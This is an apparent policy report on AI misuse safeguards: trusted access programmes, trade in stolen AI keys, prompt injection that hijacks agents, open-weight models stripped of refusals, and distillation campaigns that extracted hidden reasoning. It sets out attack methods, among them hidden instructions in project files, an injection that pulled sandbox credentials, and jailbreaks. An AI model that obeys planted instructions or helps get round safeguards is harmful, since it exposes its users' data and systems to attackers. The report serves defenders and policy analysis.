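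If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra time falls towards zero and the figures in the table's last column move towards those in the unprotected column. The number of successes doesn't jump immediately, because attackers still have months of work to do. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a company that kept a promise to repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would have acted in time.

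A month would be far too long for many cyberattacks; the ShinyHunters and Google cases took hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that develop quickly or need only a few requests. The model suits biological weapons better, because the physical work gives the provider time to react, but it covers only novices, not trained scientists like those Anthropic found using Claude.

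If attackers could already easily use a rival company's equally capable but badly protected model, the chances in the "without the assistant" column would rise to those in the unprotected column. The new assistant's uplift would then be about zero, because nobody would bother to get round its safeguards, but attackers would still succeed ten times a year.

### Trusted access

The classifiers' main difficulty is that an honest security tester and an extortionist can send the same request. Trusted access programmes therefore check customers and relax the safeguards for those who pass. Anthropic does this by offering one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser cyber and biology safeguards and is for organisations that Anthropic approves through its Cyber or Life Sciences Verification Program.

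A hospital's security team could use Fable 5.1, the previous version, to look for flaws in its own software. If the team asked it to write an exploit or carry out a penetration test, Anthropic's system would pass the request to a less capable Opus model. To use the stronger model for that work, the team would have to apply for Mythos. The same limits would apply to the extortion gang, which would have to pass as a legitimate security organisation to get Mythos.

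OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme describes a similar arrangement with more levels. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes certain models less likely to refuse tasks such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red, which is open only to organisations, covers authorised security assessments and reduces refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. An organisation needs a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. The relaxed settings are off by default, so an administrator must enable them for particular staff or projects.

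For biology, OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity and their affiliation with an organisation, and to describe a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

These programmes exist partly because safeguards obstruct useful work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's, and its newer biology safeguards interrupt harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85% less often than the originals. But Fable 5.1 still sends life science research and development questions to an Opus model, so a vaccine researcher without special access has to use a weaker system for them.

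The burden falls most heavily on people outside large institutions. OpenAI's life science programme is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. An independent researcher who finds flaws in hospital equipment might be as trustworthy as a large security firm but have much less evidence of it to show a reviewer.

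Companies have disagreed about how widely to open access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, while OpenAI was trying to reach many more defenders through identity checks. Anthropic has since widened its programme, but both companies still choose who gets access. Their choices affect competition as well as safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security firms, alongside talent, data and infrastructure.

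### The difficulty of vetting

A reviewer can check an applicant's passport and call their employer, but neither check shows what the applicant intends to do. The scientists in Anthropic's biological cases worked on dual-use research at real institutions. Some could probably have given a real affiliation and a research purpose that fitted their employer's mission, especially if they worked at a military institute. These checks are much better at excluding a ransom gang with a fake company than a state laboratory with a secret programme.

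Larger programmes also find it harder to keep malicious members out. If one approved applicant in 1,000 were malicious, a programme with 40 members would probably have none, while one with 10,000 would have about ten, all using models with weaker safeguards than the public gets. A legitimate organisation may also have a dishonest employee. Approved accounts therefore still need monitoring, and they are attractive to thieves. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is harder to copy than a password.

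Another approach is to give people a model's results without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a security alert or a patch (code that repairs a flaw). A small hospital could then benefit from a powerful model without passing the checks for direct access. Some risk remains, because attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, as they did with exploit_agent.

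## Stolen access and hijacked agents

An attacker who can't pass a provider's checks can use the access of somebody who has. The attacker can steal that person's key or sign-in token for an AI service and send requests as them, or trick their agent into misusing the files, passwords and permissions it already has.

### The trade in stolen access

Security researchers call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking". Sysdig, a cloud security company, traces the first documented cases to mid-2024. LLMjacking has since become an organised trade.

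Anthropic reports that resellers most often get stolen access from honest customers who have accidentally left keys in public code, phone apps, websites or containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). Thieves search these places automatically. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys.

Other thieves use malware to copy sign-in tokens from people's computers. Gizmodo explains that a stolen token lets the thief skip both the password and the second login check until the token expires.

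Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions aimed at exposed AI services, according to Techzine. The security company Pillar Security linked them to a campaign that found, tested and sold access. The sessions were attempts against decoys, so their number is weak evidence of how much real access the campaign obtained.

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026) describes what Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, learned from investigating thefts of AI access. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that some groups now specialise in breaking in, while others, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", sell the access. A mixer pools stolen keys behind a single gateway, which forwards subscribers' requests using the victims' keys.

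*Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) describes a mixer called Jet Night that offered supposedly unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month and shifted almost $1 million in costs to one victim. Google's researchers also found criminals selling access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at up to 97% off, according to *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (IT之家, 2026), which relays a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost about $200 a month, so the largest discount would reduce that to about $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account, so a ban is only a minor inconvenience for the buyer.

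The size of this market is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because some of the access isn't stolen and many buyers may only want a discount. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes resellers who exploit free sign-up credits and offers for start-ups. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found people creating accounts on an industrial scale with fake identities and disposable email addresses. Okta thinks it highly probable that users in China, where the leading American models are unavailable, are getting round the restrictions.

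### Why attackers want stolen keys

A thief who has no use for AI can still resell a stolen key. The key also gives an attacker free computing, which matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent may make thousands of requests during one task. In the incidents Google investigated, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day at some companies and reached $1 million at others before the victims revoked the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one case in which an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours.

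Free computing weakens one of the main limits on unskilled attackers, who could otherwise afford only a few attempts with an unreliable agent. Hultquist adds that defenders need the same AI tools and have to pay full price for them.

Some thieves use the victim's account to do more than send requests to models. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who ran agents in a victim's cloud systems and resold access to several models under a new brand name. The attacker also installed a backdoor that queried an AI model about its instructions and then ran commands on the victim's machine.

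Finally, a stolen key helps hide the attacker, because the provider's account records lead investigators first to the key's legitimate owner. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during their break-ins and switched their own work to them. They used one business's key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity company.

Stolen keys only partly hide who is using them, because the provider can still see the requests. Anthropic has connected activity on stolen keys to particular groups.

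### Three groups that targeted AI access

GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 political, media and related organisations, ran a month-long campaign in 2026 entirely on stolen keys. The activist wrote a program to search public containers for exposed keys and test them. Other software spread the agents' requests across the working keys, so the requests mixed with the owners' legitimate traffic. Losing one key would therefore have done little to disrupt the campaign.

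Claude helped the activist develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a password and worked on at least four sites. Agents also copied about 140,000 records from a political campaigning platform, including people's political opinions. The activist combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and published a search service on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

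The second group, GTG-50021, had Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking members who advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software they supplied also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which the malware stayed on the victim's computer. If the victim reset a stolen account, the malware collected the new login too, so resetting didn't help until someone removed the malware.

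GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group, targeted AI companies. It had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. It then found an AI vendor that ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate tests from other systems. The group extracted the sandbox's credentials by inserting malicious instructions. The stolen credentials included the keys from several AI providers that the vendor used for its live products.

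The group's software automatically switched to the stolen keys and continued attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. Over about four days, the group tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies, with small changes for each. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them lost keys. The group's stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but the group tried more than a dozen approaches without success.

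A key stolen from an ordinary customer normally gives access only to the models that customer may use. A key from an organisation in a trusted access programme would be worth much more to thieves. Anthropic reports that some groups have targeted vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes to reach restricted models.

### Protecting keys and accounts

Identity checks at sign-up do little against a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed them. Stronger sign-in methods help more, but they don't protect the token issued after sign-in. The hardware-backed passkeys that OpenAI requires for its cyber programme make it hard to log in as somebody else, but a thief who copies that token may not need to log in.

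GTG-50020 also exploited identity checks. It sent people to imitation verification pages that passed their details to the real service, and once the victims had completed a genuine check, the group took over the verified session. Anthropic doesn't connect this method to AI accounts in particular, but it could work on any service that relies on such checks. Sign-up checks are more useful against the invented identities that Okta found, which supply a different part of the resale market.

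The better defences limit what a stolen key can do and how long it works. If the key that the ShinyHunters affiliates used for three weeks had expired after a day, they would have had to keep finding new ones. Short lifetimes are less useful against thieves who run up a $100,000 bill in a day or who can create their own keys. TechRadar reports that a group Google calls UNC6993 tried to create extra keys and switch on more services in victims' accounts. Antipov traces that case to a badly configured key for a service account, which is an account meant for a program rather than a person. A key that could only send requests to one model would have let the group do much less.

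Google recommends restricting each key to particular models and uses, replacing keys regularly and setting spending caps. A cap stops requests automatically, while an alert depends on someone being available to act on it. But caps work better against resellers than against people planning a break-in. As a hypothetical example, if a firm that normally spends $50 a day on AI set a cap of $200, a reseller with hundreds of subscribers would reach it within minutes, but an attacker who needed only $100 of computing to break into a hospital would never reach it.

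Detecting that attacker depends on noticing a change in how the key is used. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security incident, since several victims had never switched on the services that thieves used in their name. Very small test requests are another warning sign, because thieves send them to check that a key works. Hultquist warned that attackers can hide easily in companies that have just adopted AI, because those companies expect their usage to jump. An attacker like GTG-50029, who spreads work over many keys, may also change each key's usage too little for its owner to notice. The provider has a better chance of detecting the attacker, because it can compare requests across all its customers.

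### How attackers hijack an agent

Instead of stealing a key, an attacker may be able to hijack an agent the target already has. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, so that it follows them as if they came from its owner. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent whose user asks it to find a popular project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's introductory file telling AI systems to download and run a program. The agent reads the file as part of its task and may then run the attacker's program on the user's computer.

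The attack works because a model receives its owner's instructions and the text of the file together, and cannot reliably tell commands from information. The attacker only has to put text on a web page, in an email or in a document that the agent will read. They need no AI account and never contact the provider, so sign-up checks cannot screen them.

Attackers can also tamper with add-ons. Many agents use tools written by strangers and "skills", which are packages of instructions and programs for a particular task. An agent chooses a tool partly by reading its description, so a false description can mislead the agent even if the tool contains no malicious code. A tool can also be harmless when someone inspects it and become harmful later.

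An attacker's gain from hijacking an agent depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to read referral letters and book appointments. If the agent can also open patient records and send email, a letter with hidden instructions might get it to send those records to an extortionist. An agent that can only suggest appointment times would be of little use to the extortionist.

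A stolen key gives the gang a capable model but no access to the hospital's systems. A hijacked agent already has that access, though the gang may have only limited control over it. Attackers can combine the two methods, as GTG-50020 did when it used malicious instructions to obtain keys. A provider's safeguards may miss a hijacking because sending a file to an outside address looks like ordinary office work unless one knows that nobody at the hospital asked for it.

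### Which safeguards work against which attacks

The broadest recent review, *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), covers 98 papers, security advisories and other sources available by July 2026. It identifies 284 distinct attacks on agents and 452 safeguards. The table groups the attacks by how they work.

| Kind of attack | Number found | Most relevant safeguards | Main gap |
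|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 57 | Separating instructions from other text, filters | Filters miss reworded instructions and those spread over several messages |
| Tampered tools and descriptions | 70 | Checking descriptions, approved lists, limited permissions | A tool can change after approval |
| Poisoned memory or document stores | 34 | Controls on what the agent stores, detection | Instructions can lie dormant until a later task |
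| Attacks passed between agents | 18 | Monitoring the whole group | Harmless-looking messages can combine into a harmful one |
| Hidden backdoors | 19 | Detection, recovery | The bad behaviour appears only after a trigger |
| Attacks on agents that use computers or write code | 24 | Limited permissions, isolation | The agent still reads the malicious instructions |
| Malicious skills and software suppliers | 51 | Checks on origin, fixed versions | A genuine signature doesn't make a skill safe |
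| Manipulated goals and plans | 11 | Checks on the whole plan | Each step can look legitimate by itself |

These numbers show what researchers have written about, not how often attackers use each method. Tool attacks form the largest group partly because researchers have described many variants of them.

There is little evidence that the safeguards work. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 of these pairs had been tested. Protection was strong in 32 of the tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139, so tests have shown strong protection for only about one in 20 of the 660 pairs. The untested safeguards may work well, but a company choosing among them can't know which ones do.

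Some obvious defences have worked poorly. In one test where the documents an agent consulted were poisoned, a filter for unnatural text and a step that reworded the agent's searches both gave limited protection. A filter for harmful content also did little against malicious instructions in a tool's description, perhaps because such instructions can look like ordinary technical directions.

The review's judgements are also uncertain. Before resolving their differences, the two people who classified the material agreed on the kind of attack in 79% of the cases they had both recorded, but on what a safeguard directly protects in only 41%. The total number of weak results is therefore more informative than how the review matched each safeguard to a kind of attack.

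### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Dehghantanha advises people who build agents to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives. The practical question is then how much damage the agent could do. Only 48 of the 452 safeguards reviewed by Truong-Le and colleagues contain that damage, while 388 try to prevent or detect the attack.

Giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, known as least privilege, is the most direct way to limit damage. The hospital's booking agent needs to read referral letters and see free appointments, but it doesn't need to export patient records. Overly broad permissions are especially dangerous in cloud systems, where an attacker can use an agent's token to move into other parts of the company. Least privilege is harder to apply to a general assistant because its owner wants it to handle unplanned tasks. The owner could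 grant permissions one task at a time, though this would be less convenient.

Isolation puts the agent in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the internet. The vendor that GTG-50020 attacked had a sandbox but kept live keys inside it, so a successful injection gave the group the keys it needed to continue elsewhere. A safer design keeps the keys hidden from the agent in a separate program that makes approved requests on its behalf. Even then, a hijacked agent could misuse the requests the program allows.

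The system can wait for a person's approval before taking consequential actions, such as paying a supplier or sending records outside the hospital. This helps only if the person understands what they are approving. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a compromised agent can give a misleading explanation or split a harmful action into innocent-looking steps. An approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and files instead of the agent's summary. Requests also have to be rare enough for people to read, because someone who gets hundreds a day will probably start approving them without looking.

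Cleaning up after an attack has received the least attention. Of the 452 safeguards, 14 repair a compromised system and two support the wider recovery, such as keeping records for investigators and warning others. If an agent has already saved a malicious email's instructions to memory or passed them to another agent, the owner has to clear the memory, replace every key the agent could reach and find out what it did while hijacked, as well as delete the email. Restoring an earlier copy of the system is safe only if the attacker hasn't tampered with that copy. GTG-50029 altered one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

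## Downloadable models and copies of closed ones

Spending caps, short-lived keys and account bans work only when someone other than the attacker runs the model. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own or rented computers, so the developer never receives their requests.

### What the developer loses

If someone discovers that a hosted model helps with a dangerous task, the provider can add a classifier the same day, but an attacker who already has an open-weight model can keep using the old copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, while opening it is irreversible. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that makes the GLM open-weight models and so has an interest in releasing more of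 them.

The attacker can also remove the model's trained refusals. Fine-tuning slightly adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to respond as it does in a set of example requests and answers. Developers can use this method to teach refusals, but anyone who has the weights can use it to teach the model to comply instead. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. People who fine-tune a model for legitimate purposes sometimes weaken its refusals by accident.

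The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps some attackers from running or altering them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.ai released under a permissive licence, has 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 160 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the strongest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, but they add that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Smaller models also catch up. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

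Attackers often don't need to alter the weights. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a security consultant also told Axios for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the previous version, GLM-5.2, was to jailbreak.

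Open models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $100 could afford one attempt with Opus or 84 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was less capable at this kind of attack.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Epoch AI estimates it with an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's equivalent index for hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, run their own tests. Dehghantanha compared scores on twelve security benchmarks in a survey of AI and software flaws.

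| Ability compared | Measured by | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (GLM-5.2) | AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (GLM-5.2) | AISI | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking (GLM-5.3) | CAISI, cited by Dehghantanha | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Hacking index (GLM-5.3) | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
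| Twelve security benchmarks | Dehghantanha | November 2026 | About 8 months (5.4 to 10) |

The choice of test accounts for some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

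It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for hacking through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months to four.

An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests in July 2026 of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, while the leading American models reached it on 20 tasks on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network. The network had no active defenders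 and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that the model can attack small, badly defended organisations once it is inside their networks.

GLM-5.3 followed a month later and was much stronger. Dehghantanha cites a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners four months earlier because of its hacking ability.

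Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of the lag for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but this doesn't measure the quality of its answers.

### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models became widely available.

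After a flaw is found, the software's maker has to write a fix and users have to install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its fixes before it ships them. GLM-5.3 used published fixes to develop working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have used them to steal files and saved passwords from a user who merely loaded a malicious page.

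So a software maker that publishes thousands of AI-discovered fixes may also give attackers thousands of clues. Makers can reduce this danger by shipping each fix as soon as they publish it. A hospital outside the partner programme can't use the restricted model during the lag. It benefits only if its suppliers repair their software and its staff install the updates in time.

### Testing a model as an attacker would alter it

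A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, so it has to find out before release what somebody could turn the model into. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight release in several years. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which the company's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

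For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained gpt-oss on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. The altered model still did worse overall than OpenAI's closed o3 model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy calls for extra safeguards.

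According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one biological test, which covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, so anyone could already download a model that gave that level of help. OpenAI still concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add some biological capability.

The study gave much better evidence than a test of the unaltered model, but it measured only what one team could do with the methods of August 2025. Anyone with the same weights can now apply newer methods, data and tools. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 also leaves out the monitoring of o3. When two models score equally, the one whose provider can't ban an attacker carries more risk, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

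Tests of newer models have mostly been less thorough in this respect. AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the open models it tested, and says it probably slightly underestimated them. AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that every developer of a frontier open-weight model simulate malicious fine-tuning and other alterations before release. Even a thorough simulation can miss an ability, because testers may not find the methods that bring it out (the capability elicitation problem).

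### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is probably the most durable protection for an open-weight model. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker who removes the refusals recovers it. If the material was never in the training data, the attacker has to supply it and train the model on it.

Tse and colleagues cite several experiments that support this, including O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien's team removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information when a tester included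 it in the request. An agent with a search tool could therefore regain some of the removed information if it was available in a source the agent could search.

These models were tiny by the standards of late 2026, and researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave out specialist papers on dangerous viruses without making the model much less useful generally, but many of the skills needed to find software flaws also make a model a good programmer.

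### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards so hard to undo that an attacker would have to do something closer to training a new model. One version, "unlearning", tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Results so far are poor. Tse and colleagues report that attackers can often remove such protections with a few steps of fine-tuning. They also report that researchers broke leading unlearning methods with as few as ten training examples unrelated to the dangerous subject, because the knowledge had only been hidden.

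Testing can also overstate how well these defences work. If researchers try only the attacks they designed a defence to stop, they may miss a slightly different attack that would defeat it. Other proposals include putting dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model that the developer does not release, and encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved hardware. Researchers have tested the first only on small models, and nobody has shown that the second works on a frontier model.

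Developers can also publish a classifier alongside the weights. It helps honest companies that build products on the model, but an attacker can choose not to run it.

### Staged release and withholding

A developer can offer a model to a few users first and publish the weights later. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then opened it more widely through an API, and finally published the weights.

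The two-week delay let outsiders study the model while Z.ai could still change its mind, but it gave defenders little time. Anthropic's partners had four months with Mythos Preview, and many organisations take more than two weeks to install an urgent update. The strengthened controls also did little to prevent misuse, judging by the results that Fasano and colleagues published six weeks after the announcement.

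Limiting downloads to approved users would allow outside research for longer, but a single approved user could leak the file. Once copies circulate, sites that host models can remove dangerous versions and check who downloads them. Tse and colleagues regard these sites as one of the main remaining points of control, but acknowledge that restrictions on the original model often disappear when somebody uploads an altered copy.

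Withholding a model's weights keeps every safeguard in place but gives up all the benefits of openness. It protects the public only until another developer releases something similar. Dehghantanha measured how long open-weight models took to reach a given level after the first system of any kind did, including systems closed to the public. For finding and confirming software flaws, the delay was about ten months for a competent level and about a year for an expert level. Someone could also steal the weights, or copy a hosted model's abilities without access to them.

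### Copying a closed model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. To copy somebody else's model without permission, a company sends it a very large number of requests, discards the bad replies and trains its own model on the rest. The most valuable replies include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, because the student can learn how to approach problems as well as what to answer.

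The student doesn't inherit the teacher's protections, and the copier can delete any refusals from the recordings before training. In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic reports from its own research that a student can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the recordings contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. This suggests that filtering training data by topic may remove less danger than it appears to.

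Since February 2026, Anthropic has linked campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies. It gives volumes for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies |
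| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers who used programming agents |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted and cleaned Claude's reasoning through rotating fake accounts |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, several times as many as Moonshot. The other two companies got their recordings less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to American models, apparently to collect the conversations. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and the volumes don't show how much any of the resulting models improved.

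The Z.ai case has the closest connection to misuse. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles. They first tried using Anthropic's Fable, but its cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so they collected solutions from another American company's best model and graded them mainly with Claude Opus 4.6. Fable's strong safeguards therefore protected its hacking skills against copying as well as direct misuse, but Z.ai turned to models with weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3's weights are now public, so any attacker who downloads them may gain some of what the model learned this way.

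Distillation may also leave gaps in the copied model's abilities. The Decoder suggested it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. The teacher model's safeguards could have blocked requests for exploits, so that the student had no examples to learn from, but this explanation is a guess.

### Making copying harder

Someone copying a closed model has to send far more requests than an ordinary criminal, which gives the provider more to detect. Anthropic looks for networks of linked accounts and tries to trace them to one organisation, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic can also require suspicious accounts to prove their identity, and it uses classifiers to detect and block attempts to copy its models.

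Other measures make the recordings less useful. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Fable 5.1 stops new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a common way to trick the model into revealing more. Copiers have adapted to such measures before. One company tried more than 12,000 different requests to expose Claude's reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek both found a way to recover full reasoning that Anthropic had meant to hide.

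Partial success may not be enough, because Anthropic found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If Anthropic's defences had stopped 90% of Alibaba's requests, about 15 million exchanges would still have got through. Providers also cannot prevent a reseller from saving conversations with real customers and selling them later. The counter-measures will therefore probably do more to raise the cost of copying and lengthen the lag than to prevent copying.

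### The argument over open release

Open weights have benefits that hosted models can't fully match. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal workings, check its developer's claims and repeat experiments. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to a supplier. Users also don't depend on one company's decisions, as Fable 5's customers did when Anthropic suspended it in June 2026.

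Defenders use this freedom too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk nonprofit, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

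Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues more broadly that defenders have advantages over attackers, because they are more numerous, have more computing power, and can check software with AI before releasing it. He adds that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain from AI. Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models, where providers can watch and block them. Anthropic's later report counts against this expectation, since it describes spies, extortionists and activists who all relied on Claude. His argument about skilled attackers also barely applies to unskilled ones, whom a cheap open model might help more.

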